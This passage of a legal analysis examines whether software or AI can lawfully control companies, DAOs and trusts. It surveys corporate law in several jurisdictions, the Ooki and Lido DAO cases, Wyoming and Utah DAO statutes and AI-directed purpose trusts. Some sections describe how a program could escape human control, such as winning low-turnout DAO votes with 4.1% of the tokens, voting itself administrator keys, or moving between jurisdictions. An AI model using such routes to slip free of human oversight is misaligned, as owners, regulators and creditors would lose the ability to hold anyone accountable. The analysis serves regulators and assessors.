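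LoPucki tested this by forming a real Delaware company, BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. The state accepted the filing. Bayern had thought the human-director rule made a corporation without humans impossible, but LoPucki concluded that the rule is only a default. Several corporate-law scholars had already read the section that way, and the wording supports them. The filing adds little support, because the state's acceptance of a certificate does not settle whether a court would uphold it. LoPucki presumably controlled the LLC too, so he did not test a company that nobody controlled.

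A corporation like this is at least easier to spot than a software-run LLC, because the clause that removes the board must be in the certificate the company files with the state, while an LLC's operating agreement stays private. A bank officer who finds such a clause should ask who controls the manager it names.

LoPucki also describes two corporations that manage each other, with the parent issuing no shares. A few courts have treated founders as the owners of a company that never issued shares. Under those rulings, a founder or a founder's creditors might be able to remove the software. LoPucki thinks careful planning could prevent this, but no court has considered such a pair.

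Under the model act, shareholders can agree to eliminate the board, and a sole shareholder can do so alone. Whoever receives the board's powers also takes on a director's liability. Partnerships need even less adjustment. A limited partnership must have a general partner, who manages it, and a limited partner, who mainly invests. Both partners can be companies, and lawyers routinely use a shell corporation as the general partner. Two companies can also form a general partnership.

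So American law requires no human in any of its common business forms, if LoPucki reads it correctly. But in each of these structures, another entity must take the human's place, and software must already control that entity. If a court refused to let software control an LLC, software's control of the corporation that the LLC manages would also be in doubt.

Companies with publicly traded shares are a practical exception. LoPucki expects that investors would be unlikely to buy shares in a company without a board, and that software controlling a public company would need reputable people to serve as directors. Such people might agree, since they already join boards that a single shareholder can dismiss at any time.

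### LoPucki's survey outside the United States

LoPucki then examined eight places, chosen for their variety, and reported on the common company form in each that was most open to software. The table gives his findings as of 2018, from most to least open.

| Form | Humans the law requires | Can two such entities own each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Yes |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | None | Doubtful |
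| UK company | One director | No |
| Chinese limited liability company | One director and one supervisor | Yes |
| German GmbH | One director | Yes |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | Yes |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Yes |
| Swiss limited liability company | One managing director | No |

All eight require an owner, so none would allow a zero-member company, but in all eight the owner can be another company.

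Only two of the eight entity forms in LoPucki's survey can do without a human, and both come from places that sell companies mainly to foreigners. Because he picked the most receptive form in each place, the survey provides little evidence about most forms. It therefore does not support his claim in the abstract that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of a large majority of entity forms in most countries. In the body of the article, he concludes more narrowly that software could control at least one form in most jurisdictions, sometimes only through human nominees.

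Whether that control would be lawful depends on why the law requires a human. LoPucki argues that, outside Switzerland and China, the required humans are there to be accountable and need not exercise independent judgment. Indian law supports him fairly well, because designated partners handle the partnership's filings and are liable for penalties if it breaks the partnership statute, but need not run the business. His argument is weaker for Britain and Germany, where the human is a director. LoPucki says that nearly every legal system forbids directors simply to obey a shareholder, but that many do it anyway. Their obedience is evidence that software could control such a company in practice, but not that it could do so lawfully.

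Based on the survey, software can probably control many American company forms, and a few offshore ones, with no human present. In most of the other places surveyed, it needs a human to hold a role in name only, and that human may be breaking the law by staying passive.

### How a permissive law can spread

A strict statute in one country may achieve little because of the internal affairs doctrine. LoPucki points out that a company can form in a permissive place and do business almost anywhere else. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though the arrangement avoided Denmark's minimum-capital rule. In 1987, Delaware's highest court applied Panama's law to a Panamanian parent company and so let its Delaware subsidiary vote shares in it. Delaware's statute would have forbidden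 this.

An existing company can change its legal home without moving its operations by selling its assets to a new company elsewhere, merging into one, or converting into a foreign company. Six of the eight jurisdictions in the survey allowed at least one of these routes both in and out, while Japan and China allowed none. Some routes were narrow, and the result for Britain depended partly on European merger rules from before the UK left the European Union. Delaware and Nevada go further and let a foreign company become a local one while keeping its original registration, so it already has a legal home there if its original jurisdiction becomes hostile.

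LoPucki expects states that compete for registration fees to end up offering the least restrictive company law. If so, a ban on software-controlled companies would fail until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

He illustrates the difficulty with ten jurisdictions, each 90% likely to adopt a ban. If a program had a copy of its company in all ten, on average one copy would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%, since the chance of ten bans is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The real chance could be lower, because legislatures copy one another and international bodies press them to act together.

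### What a host state can still control

A company that escapes its home state's law still has to operate somewhere, and LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any assets the company keeps within its borders and make compliance with local rules a condition of doing business there. A state can therefore refuse to license any clinic or lender that has no named human responsible for it, even if the company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

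Some places also regulate the internal affairs of foreign companies. California applies parts of its corporate law to companies incorporated elsewhere but based mainly in the state, and Switzerland applies its own liability rules to people who act for a foreign company managed from Switzerland. LoPucki argues that rules like California's govern shareholder meetings and the election of directors, which hardly matter in a company run by software. He is right about those rules, but a legislature worried about software could write different ones. American states would face constitutional limits because they cannot unduly burden trade between states. Delaware's highest court also regards the internal affairs doctrine as constitutionally required. These limits restrict a state's power over a foreign company's internal governance far more than its power over the company's conduct.

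Burri also argues that countries recognise each other's companies partly because they know the forms and what people use them for, so a court might not recognise a foreign LLC that exists to house a program.

The history of the human-director rule also fits poorly with a simple race to the bottom. LoPucki describes the UK as a major exporter of companies, yet the UK went from allowing corporate directors without restriction to requiring at least one human director, and then passed legislation to restrict corporate directors further. Delaware has also kept its human-director rule, though this is weaker evidence because founders can opt out of having a board. Competition for incorporations may discourage new restrictions, but it has not prevented them. A bill in Argentina on companies run by AI will be a more direct test of whether governments want to attract such companies.

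### Proposals to change the human-director rule

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, would let AI systems openly manage some firms. He expects AI to acquire self-awareness and general intelligence, and argues that the law could then make it a legal person. As a legal person, an AI could manage a firm in its own right rather than as equipment the firm owns. Rhee would allow this only in private firms that are not corporations, such as partnerships and LLCs. Companies can already manage these firms, while corporate managers must be human. He defends the distinction by arguing that corporations have always been the more important businesses and can do more harm to outsiders.

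This compromise is appealing because it follows a line already in the statutes, but that line is less firm than Rhee suggests if a Delaware corporation can replace its board with an LLC. An AI could then manage the LLC, as Rhee proposes, and through it the corporation. Legal form is also only a rough guide to how much damage a business can do, since a private LLC may be very large. The compromise therefore depends heavily on Rhee's additional conditions: federal registration and reporting, capital requirements in return for limited liability, and rules for removing an AI manager. Federal registration would also reduce the incentive to shop among states for lenient rules. These conditions would be useful even without legal personhood for AI, and they could apply to today's software-controlled LLCs.

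Others would allow boards without human directors. The 2017 post on Oxford Law Blogs favours letting service companies act as a corporation's board. Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that corporations should be able to choose AI directors, because these have strengths that humans lack and the usual reasons for requiring human directors fail. But one function of a human director is to give courts someone they can question or disqualify. A service company could provide such a person if the law required a responsible human behind it, but an AI director with no responsible human behind it could not.

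Reyes argues that the law should look at how a particular system works and at the people and rules around it. She is wary of relying on company form or a general theory of AI personhood. Her approach suits a judge examining one company, but a registrar who processes thousands of filings needs a simpler rule, such as requiring each company to name a human.

### One-person companies in China

Many businesses that run largely on AI already have a named human. Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) describes a cap seller in Hangzhou who had planned to hire a team but now uses 80 AI agents to follow fashions abroad, design caps and answer customers. His business can now produce more than 2,000 new designs a month. The number of communities that support such founders grew from about 90 in March 2026 to more than 800 by the end of August.

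*Beyond sci-fi* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses "one-person company" for entrepreneurs who rely on AI and work alone or in tiny teams, but the term can also refer to a legal form. The paper reports that China had over 16 million one-person limited liability companies in June 2025, or 27.4% of all its enterprises. This count includes companies whether or not they use AI, so it does not measure how many businesses are run by software.

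Junhai Liu, a law professor at Renmin University, wants courts to distinguish the two meanings (*Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Using AI does not change a business's legal form or make the AI a shareholder or director. By default, the company that deploys the AI and benefits from it is responsible for what the AI does. If one of the cap seller's agents ordered ten times too much fabric, the supplier's claim would ordinarily be against his company.

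Under Liu's approach, a court should first identify the business from the register, the contracts, the flow of money and control of the algorithms, and only then decide who is liable. If the business is a sole proprietorship, the owner has unlimited liability, whatever the business is called. If it is a registered one-person company, the owner has limited liability but must prove that the company's assets are separate from their own. An owner who pays company bills from a personal account may fail that test. Running the company alone with AI is not, by itself, a reason to remove limited liability.

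Liu would also base the owner's duties of care and record-keeping on how autonomous the AI is, and would require that a human confirm important decisions and be able to take over in an emergency. These duties matter because one person cannot closely monitor 80 agents.

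## Judging an organisation run by blockchain code

The cap seller in Hangzhou is one named person directing 80 programs. In a DAO, thousands of people, many of them known only by an account number, can vote on what one set of programs should do. A DAO needs no board, and no public record has to show that it exists unless somebody registers it, so it looks easy for software to take over. How easy it actually is depends mostly on who can change the code and how many people vote.

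### Code, tokens and keys

Ooki DAO, an online service for betting on the prices of virtual currencies, had the usual parts of a DAO. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes them in its 2023 judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, a case brought by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC.

1. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that acts when set conditions occur. It need not be a contract in the legal sense. Ooki's smart contracts took customers' collateral, lent them currency from a common pool and settled their bets.
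2. Governance tokens are digital units that carry votes. People who supplied money to Ooki's pool received them.
3. The treasury is the DAO's common fund. Ooki's collected the fees that customers paid.
4. Administrator keys are secret codes that let whoever has them rewrite the smart contracts, suspend trading and move the funds.

Ooki's founders first ran the service through an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, which held the keys. In August 2021 the company transferred control to the DAO, whose token holders then governed the service by voting.

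In a typical DAO vote, someone publishes a proposal, token holders vote on it, and smart contracts carry out the result. In some DAOs, though, a few people hold the keys and carry out the results by hand, so they can refuse to do so. An assessor should find out who holds the keys before examining how the tokens are distributed.

### Where an AI could fit in

An AI could hold tokens and vote with them, because a blockchain checks only that the right key signed the vote. Whether the AI can own the tokens is a separate question of property law.

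An AI could also write the proposals that people vote on. Humans still decide if the voters read the proposals and sometimes reject them. But voters who approve everything are in the same position as a director who has promised to follow a program.

The most complete form of control would be a smart contract that carries out the AI's decisions. This differs from an ordinary smart contract, which only follows fixed rules. If a program pays a supplier once a delivery arrives, anyone who can read the code can work out in advance what it will do. An AI that chooses the supplier is exercising judgment, and nobody can predict its choice by reading the smart contract. Large AI models also run on ordinary servers, because every computer that maintains a blockchain would otherwise have to repeat their calculations. The smart contract would therefore contain only a short rule, such as "pay whoever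 this key names", and the AI would supply the name from a server that somebody pays for and can probably switch off.

Wyoming's definition of a smart contract, which the legislature revised in *Senate File No. SF0068* (2022), covers code that acts on "the occurrence or nonoccurrence of specified conditions". A rule that carries out instructions signed with a particular key fits this definition, but the AI that uses the key probably does not. So a law that lets smart contracts help manage a company does not clearly make an AI a manager. It may not need to, because under Bayern's theory of operating agreements, a company can make an AI's output one of the conditions.

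### How 4.1% of the tokens can decide

Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens with one vote each, and a simple majority of the votes cast passes a proposal. If 8% of the tokens vote, 40,001 of the 80,000 votes are enough to win. A program that holds 41,000 tokens, or 4.1% of the total, can then pass any proposal even if the other 39,000 votes all go against it.

Software suits this position because it can vote every time with almost no effort, while most people lose interest. It could also use one vote to increase its influence over the next. An investor's complaint against another DAO, Lido, alleged that an investment firm called Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for selling more tokens to itself. A program with a working majority could do the same, or vote to give itself the administrator keys.

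The program would keep control only while turnout among the other token holders stayed low. If the holders of another 2,001 tokens voted no, it would lose by 41,001 to 41,000. People hold the remaining 959,000 tokens in this example, so they still supervise the software in the sense that they can overrule it. But they have to notice in time, and they may be unable to recover money that has already left the treasury.

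A minimum turnout, or quorum, would help. With a quorum of 10%, the vote above would not count. Wyoming's default voting rules differ for its two kinds of DAO. For a DAO that registers as an LLC, *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-102* defines a majority as more than half of the interests eligible to vote. If each token counts as one interest, the program would need 500,001 tokens. For a nonprofit DAO, the *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) counts only the interests that take part, so 41,000 would be enough to choose administrators, sell property or rewrite the rules. A DAO's own documents can override either default, so a bank officer should look up the figure there.

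### Ooki DAO and the help chat box

A DAO that never registers is still subject to the law. According to the CFTC, Ooki's founders believed that moving to a DAO would put their service beyond the reach of regulators. When the CFTC sued the DAO in 2022, it had to find a way to deliver the court papers. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* describes how it used the help chat box and discussion forum on Ooki's website.

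Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that this was valid service. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023), the CFTC did not have to serve each token holder, and the DAO had received actual notice. Suing the organisation rather than its members was "a litigation strategy the CFTC is permitted to make", according to a passage quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022).

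Nobody appeared in court for Ooki, so in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against it as an unincorporated association, broadly a group that acts together for a common purpose without forming a company. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, banned further violations and ordered the removal of the website. He wrote that closing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

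The judgment is firm authority that a regulator can sue a DAO, but weaker authority on what a DAO is. Ooki did not defend itself, so the judge took the CFTC's factual allegations as true, although four outside groups filed briefs on the legal questions. The court penalised only the DAO and did not have to decide whether any token holder would owe the penalty personally.

Service worked because people connected with Ooki evidently knew about the lawsuit. If an AI had answered the chat box and no human had read the message, the court would have faced the harder question of whether notifying the program amounted to notifying the organisation.

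### Lido DAO and the software defence

The same court considered personal liability in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools its customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps 5% of the rewards. Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 Lido tokens. He sued the DAO for selling unregistered securities, and also sued four investment firms as its partners.

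Lido did not respond to the lawsuit. A company called Dolphin came forward instead and argued that Lido was only autonomous software, so there was nobody to sue. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the complaint described Lido making decisions by vote, keeping a treasury and hiring more than 70 people, which he called "the actions of an entity run by people".

He then held that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they did not intend to form a partnership. Unless they have agreed otherwise, each is liable for everything the partnership owes. An investment firm can also be a partner, so being a company was no defence.

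Under Samuels's theory, the partners were those who could take a meaningful part in running the business, not everyone who bought tokens. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, and Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, so the judge kept both in the case. He thought Dragonfly was a closer call but kept it in too. He dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought tokens.

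This ruling decided whether the case could continue. The judge left open the possibility that the evidence might show a narrower partnership, perhaps of only the founders, or one that included every token holder. Another California court had already accepted broader allegations in a case about Ooki under its earlier name. According to von Rosenstiel, German law treats every holder as a partner.

The Lido ruling points to a risk for token holders who let an AI vote for them. A court would probably treat the AI as the holder's instrument. If the AI votes on every proposal and posts arguments in the forum, the holder might look more like a partner than a passive investor would.

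The ruling is less useful against a DAO that software actually runs. Dolphin lost because the complaint described many people taking part in Lido. Suppose a DAO has no employees, one program casts the deciding votes, and nobody controls the program. A partnership needs at least two persons, and the program is not a person. The founders might still be liable for what they set up, and Chhabria noted that a DAO might be open to suit even if it were not a partnership. But his reasoning depends on human participation, so it becomes harder to apply as fewer people take part.

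### Wyoming's rule that a human must be in control

Registration removes most of this uncertainty by making the DAO a legal person with limited liability. In exchange, the state can set conditions, and Wyoming has changed the ones it sets.

Wyoming's first DAO statute, the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021), let an LLC declare itself a DAO and choose whether its members or an algorithm would manage it. If it chose the algorithm, the statute gave management to the smart contract. The company still needed at least one member and a registered agent in the state to receive court papers. A note in *Working Draft 21LSO-0263* (2020) had invited legislators to consider whether an entity could hold a membership interest in an algorithm-run company.

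Wyoming allowed purely algorithmic management for less than a year. Since 2022, a DAO can vary how far members or algorithms manage it, as the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) explains. But *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109* now gives management to the members, or to the members and the smart contracts together, and requires all the smart contracts to be changeable. The legislature also added a ground for dissolution to *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114*, under which a DAO must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person".

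Few company statutes deal with software control as directly as Wyoming's. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve a Wyoming DAO LLC because no human controls it, and the court must do so if it finds that this is true. A DAO LLC with no human in control therefore cannot survive in the long term if anyone enforces the rule.

However, enforcement may be rare. The state's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* form has a box for the company to tick if it has lost human control, but a software-controlled company may never file it. The act also doesn't define "control", so it is unclear whether a member with a legal right to change the code but no keys would count as being in control.

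A larger gap is that the rule applies only to LLCs that choose to register as DAOs. The 2021 act expressly left the law for other LLCs unchanged. The dispute between Bayern and Scherer therefore still applies to an ordinary Wyoming LLC that follows software, because no clause about natural persons settles it.

### The nonprofit association with a hundred members

Wyoming's 2024 act created a second form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which is also a legal person with limited liability. According to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit DAO's* (2024), it allows "governance and operation using algorithmic means". The act has no equivalent of the rule on human control, and *Senate File No. SF0022* (2026), which amended the act from 1 July 2026, did not add one.

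The association's main safeguard is its minimum of 100 members. An AI cannot be one of them, because a member must be a "person" and the act's list of persons covers individuals, companies and other legal entities. But the list doesn't require any of the 100 to be human. On the wording alone, 100 linked offshore companies might qualify, although members must join "by mutual consent", and a judge could doubt whether 100 shell companies under one controller had given that consent.

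The association must use its profits for its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. This restriction matters less for software than for investors, because the association can pay for the servers of a program that needs only to keep running. The act also allows reasonable payment for services, including voting, so people could earn money for casting votes without reading the proposals.

The association need not appoint an agent to receive court papers. If there is no agent or administrator to serve, a claimant can serve any member, but this helps only if the claimant can identify one. Selling a building is harder because the association must record a statement naming a person with authority to transfer it, and a different person must sign the statement. Software would therefore need at least two cooperative persons, though again they could be companies.

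### Utah and the other statutes

Utah made DAOs a separate kind of legal entity, while Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont adapted the LLC, as ArentFox Schiff's *Utah "DAOs" and Don'ts* points out. Utah's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act* (2023) requires at least one organiser to be an individual. The DAO must also have an individual as its legal representative, who handles whatever it cannot do on the blockchain. The organiser can ask the state to keep their name and address off the public record, so an outsider may find only the representative.

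Utah's hardest requirement for an AI to meet is probably decentralised governance, which the act defines as decision-making "distributed among multiple persons". On a natural reading, one AI that decided everything would fail this test. The program with 4.1% of the tokens might pass, because the voting rights would still be widely spread.

The act also has an unusual rule for DAOs that refuse to obey a court judgment. Members who voted against obeying may have to pay in proportion to their share of the governance rights. A member with 4.1% could owe $41,000 on a $1,000,000 judgment. This gives human voters a good reason to vote to comply, but it doesn't cover members who didn't vote. If software cast the votes, someone has to find the person responsible for the software.

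| | Wyoming DAO LLC | Wyoming nonprofit association | Utah DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At least one | At least 100 | At least one |
| Required human | Someone in control | None | An organiser and a legal representative |
| Administrator | No such post | Optional | Optional |
| Agent for court papers | Required | Optional | Required |
| Role of code | Can share management with the members | Can govern and operate the association | Can carry out decisions that several persons share |

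Utah's amended formation rules took effect in May 2024 (history note to *Utah Code § 48-5-201*), so a registrar should use the current text.

Tennessee stayed closer to Wyoming's original model and lets a "decentralized organization" choose to be managed by smart contract. At least one member must sign the formation papers. Tennessee's general definitions of "person" include entities, so one such organisation could apparently form another. Vermont's blockchain-based LLC can use a blockchain for all or part of its governance. It is otherwise an ordinary LLC with a registered agent and a member, which can be a company. Neither state has Wyoming's rule on human control, so on paper both are more open to organisations run by software.

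New Hampshire, like Utah, treats a registered DAO as its own legal person, gives it limited liability and lists it in a public registry. An assessor there should first check whether the DAO has named a human representative. The Marshall Islands adapted its LLC law for DAOs in 2022 and, like Wyoming in 2021, allowed algorithms to manage them. It requires a local registered agent, but an agent who only forwards letters has no control over the code. A bank would learn more by asking whose identity the registry or the agent verified when the DAO was formed.

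### Two attempts to design an AI-run company

People at two American universities have explored what an AI-run entity under Wyoming law would look like. *Autonomous Generative LLC*, working notes from 2023 and 2024 linked to the MIT Media Lab, describes plans to show Wyoming legislators a company run by a language model alongside one with a human in the loop. The model might hire a contractor, negotiate a sale or try to lease property from a state senator.

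By May 2024 the plan was more modest. An AI agent would read the company's email, discard spam, summarise the rest and suggest replies. If a notice arrived about the annual filing, the agent would draft the change and a human would approve it, so a human would still make the company's decisions.

The notes are more valuable for their ideas about regulation. They suggest that members should continuously control an algorithmic manager, that outsiders should be told when they are dealing with one, and that the registered agent could be the public contact for humans who stay unnamed. They also raise the possibility of compulsory insurance. They do not report that the group ever completed an AI-run company.

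In spring 2025, students in Brooklyn Law School's technology clinic explored whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO LLC, or hold a membership interest beside human members, according to *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025). The humans would upload their values and aims, and the AI would propose actions based on them and carry out those that a majority approved. The first such company might produce inventions, give away the best and suppress the most dangerous.

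The design assumes a "legal fiction of AI personhood" so that the AI can sign contracts and owe duties to the other members. This is its hardest step, and no Wyoming statute provides for it. Bayern's approach does not need this fiction. The clinic's human majority fits present law better. If the members really can refuse a proposal, the company remains under human control and Wyoming has no reason to dissolve it, though the AI is then closer to an employee than to a manager. The school did not report that the clinic had formed the company.

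## Judging a trust or foundation that follows an AI's instructions

An LLC or a registered DAO owns its property itself, but an ordinary common-law trust is not a legal person, so a trustee has to own the property and answer for it. Hofri-Winogradow (2026), in *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?*, argues that a careful change to this rule could be desirable, partly because the property would no longer have to change hands whenever a trustee was replaced. Bayern mentions trust law in a footnote as another possible source of legal capacities for algorithms. But his LLC procedure ends with the founder leaving and nobody taking over, and a trust has no easy equivalent of that step.

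### Settlor, trustee and beneficiary

A trust usually begins when a settlor transfers property to a trustee, to manage for a beneficiary. An AI cannot ordinarily fill any of these roles. It owns nothing to put into a trust. Kentucky's current statute, in its *Definitions for chapter*, describes a beneficiary as a "person" with an interest in the trust, which excludes software. An AI cannot be a trustee either, because it cannot hold legal title and a court cannot order it to repay a loss. In most American states, only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, can serve, as the estates lawyer Steve Murphy (2025) explains in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*

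Lloyd Brown, in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), reaches the same conclusion for English law. English trustees may delegate some of their functions, but the law assumes that whoever takes them on is a legal person. A trustee who lets a program choose the investments therefore remains responsible for the choice.

Lawyers have debated for decades whether this should change. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* recounts Lawrence Solum's 1992 thought experiment about what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee. More recently, Anselmo Reyes argued that an AI could become an acceptable trustee if human "protectors" assisted it. Lloyd Brown replies that AI lacks both legal personality and the necessary judgment. A trustee selling property, for example, must normally get the best price but may refuse a higher offer from a bidder in financial difficulty. The argument about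 judgment is getting weaker, since a current AI model can easily take a bidder's finances into account, but the argument about personality still holds because a beneficiary who loses money needs someone to sue.

### Purpose trusts and trusts for animals

Some trusts have a purpose but no beneficiary. If the purpose is charitable, the state's attorney general can enforce the trust. Trusts for other purposes caused difficulty at common law because nobody had the right to make the trustee carry them out. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the common law required a beneficiary so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. If so, a legislature can allow trusts without beneficiaries as long as it provides another monitor.

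Section 408 of the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, allows a trust for the care of an animal that is alive during the settlor's lifetime. The trust ends when the animal dies. Section 409 covers trusts for other noncharitable purposes. Either kind of trust "may be enforced by a person appointed in the terms of the trust". If the terms appoint nobody, the court can appoint someone. Offshore statutes call this person an enforcer.

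The animal trust is a useful precedent because it pays for the upkeep of something that is not a legal person, without giving it any rights. But an AI is not an animal, so its upkeep would fall under section 409. The model text of that section limits enforcement to 21 years, and the official comment adds that the purpose must not be capricious. Crawford thinks the law "most likely" permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. That is plausible for a companion that somebody values, though the trust could be perpetual only in a state that has removed the time limit. A judge could more easily find a trust capricious if it maintained a program that nobody uses.

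Crawford is uneasy about purpose trusts because they give the trustee so much discretion. She proposes stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on the resources a settlor can tie up.

The Cayman Islands has more detailed rules on enforcement. Part VIII of its *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020), which a 2021 revision has since replaced, allows "special trusts" for people, purposes or both. Lawyers call them STAR trusts, after the special trusts alternative regime. The purposes need not be charitable, but they must be lawful and not contrary to public policy. Only an enforcer appointed by the trust's terms or by the court can enforce the trust, so being a beneficiary is not enough. The trustee must be, or include, a locally licensed trust company. An article on Mondaq confirms that this requirement is also in the 2021 text.

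### Directed trusts

A settlor can also split the trustee's job. The *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) allows the trust's terms to give a third party, the trust director, power over investments, payments or administration. The trustee must take reasonable action to follow the director's instructions and is not liable for doing so, unless compliance would be "willful misconduct". The trustee also has no duty to monitor the director unless the terms impose one. The director has the duties a trustee would have in the same position, including the mandatory ones, according to commentary published by the Maine Legislature.

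The uniform act requires a trust director to be a "person", meaning an individual or a legal entity, and Utah kept that word in its own *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2025). Murphy suggests that an AI could serve as a trust director, but under this wording that works only if a human or a company holds the post and consults the AI. The holder would owe a trustee's duties and might breach them by passing on the AI's decisions unread.

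If the trust deed named an AI as director, the appointment would probably fail. The trustee would then lose the act's protection for obeying a director, and a court would judge the trustee by the ordinary standard. This is an inference from the act's definitions, since the act does not mention AI. If it is correct, a trustee has more reason to be careful when the deed names an AI than when it names a company that relays the AI's decisions.

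### Statutory trusts and foundations

A statutory trust, sometimes called a business trust, is much closer to a company. It is an entity formed under a special statute, such as the Delaware act that *The Uniform Statutory Trust Entity Act* (2010) cites. Much like a company statute, Kentucky's version in the *Kentucky Revised Statutes* covers mergers, dissolution by a court and claims against a dissolved trust. A statutory trust still needs trustees, so a founder who wants software in charge would gain little by choosing one over an LLC.

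A foundation has a board or council, usually under outside supervision, as in Switzerland. A Cayman foundation company can continue without members only if it has a supervisor. Having no owners makes a foundation seem well suited to software control, but it also means there is no owner with a financial reason to object if the board simply follows a program. The supervisor's independence therefore matters more than it would in a company with shareholders.

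### A trust that must follow its own program

Suppose the founder of Maxwell's storage service puts $3,000,000 and sole ownership of its LLC into a trust, with a professional trust company as trustee. The deed names the program and requires the trustee to follow the program's decisions about its own maintenance, such as which servers to rent and when to upgrade. The trust has no beneficiary. None of the statutes above mentions AI, and no known court decision addresses such a trust, so the answers below are inferences from general rules.

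The trustee may refuse some of the program's instructions and must refuse others. The *Uniform Trust Code* does not let a deed remove the trustee's duty to act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes, and the New Mexico Legislature copied this rule into a bill. The trustee would have to refuse an instruction to spend $1,000,000 on starting a lending business, because lending is not maintenance. An instruction to rent servers at five times the market price is harder to judge, because it is maintenance but wasteful. A court can change wasteful administrative terms, so a cautious trustee would ask the court for directions before paying.

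*STAR Trusts*, by Aleisha Brown, describes a Cayman judgment from April 2024 that suggests how a court might respond. The enforcer of a purpose trust wanted to direct how the trustee used the trustee's shareholder rights, and the court approved. It considered whether the enforcer had the power to make the decision, genuinely believed that it furthered the trust's purposes, and had any conflict of interest. The central question was whether a reasonable and properly informed enforcer could have made the same decision. A trustee who had merely accepted the program's decision would struggle to show that they held such a belief or that the decision was reasonable. The court's approval also protects applicants only if they have disclosed all the relevant facts, which would presumably include the program's role.

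If the trustee misuses the money, the enforcer can sue. But section 409 does not specify who may ask a court to appoint an enforcer if the deed names none. For an animal trust, anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask, and the official comment suggests that similar reasoning applies to other purposes. A customer who relies on the storage program might therefore be able to ask. Under Cayman law, by contrast, if no capable enforcer is willing to act, the trustee must apply to the court within thirty days, and knowingly failing to do so is a crime.

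The enforcer has to make sure the trustee carries out the trust's purpose, which here is to maintain the program. Customers who lose their files cannot enforce the trust and would have to sue the LLC. The enforcer could sue the trustee for spending too little on the program. The trust therefore guarantees that someone can monitor the trustee, but the enforcer has no duty to protect the public from the program.

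A trust under the code ends if its purpose becomes unlawful, contrary to public policy or impossible. The purpose could become impossible if the program depended on a commercial AI model that its supplier withdrew, unless the deed allowed for a successor model. In Cayman, the trustee would have to ask the court to reform the trust in line with its general intent, which might allow a newer model to replace the old one.

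The court can also release money that the purpose does not need. If maintenance costs $60,000 a year, 21 years of it costs $1,260,000, ignoring inflation and investment returns. A court could find that the other $1,740,000 was surplus. Unless the deed directed otherwise, this money would go back to the founder or the founder's heirs.

The founder might be able to end the trust sooner. The code lets the founder and all the beneficiaries of a noncharitable trust end it by agreement, and it gives an enforcer the same right to consent as a beneficiary. It is unclear whether the enforcer's consent would be enough when there are no beneficiaries. If it were, the founder and a friendly enforcer could take the assets back, and the program would fail Kurki's test of whether anyone can revoke its control.

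How long the trust can last depends on where the founder creates it. In Illinois, *760 ILCS 3/409* ends a purpose trust after 21 years and distributes what is left. The model code provides only that nobody may enforce the trust after that time, so it is unclear whether a willing trustee could keep paying for servers. Arizona's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* allows 90 years. Wyoming's equivalent clause, as FindLaw prints it, contains no limit. Founders of new Cayman trusts can opt out of any limit, according to *Into Perpetuity* (Moore and Green, 2026).

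### Why a trustee is slower than an LLC

Nothing happens to trust property until the trustee acts, unlike in an LLC whose operating agreement adopts a program's output. The trustee has to check each of the AI's instructions against the trust's purpose and keep accounts, and may have to compensate for any losses from careless decisions. Lloyd Brown points out that English courts hold professional trustees to a higher standard than amateurs.

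Outsiders can also find out more about a Cayman special trust, which must keep records at the trust company's local office, including its terms, property and payments and the identities of the settlors and enforcers. These records are not public, but an investigator knows where to look for them. Anyone who knowingly runs such a trust without the required trust company can go to prison for up to five years.

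However, the trustee slows only the decisions that reach it. In the storage example, the trustee owns the LLC but doesn't have to run it. If the LLC's operating agreement puts the program in charge, the program can rent servers and sign up customers without the trustee's approval. The trustee's main power as the LLC's owner is to change that agreement, but a busy trust company may do so only after something has gone wrong.

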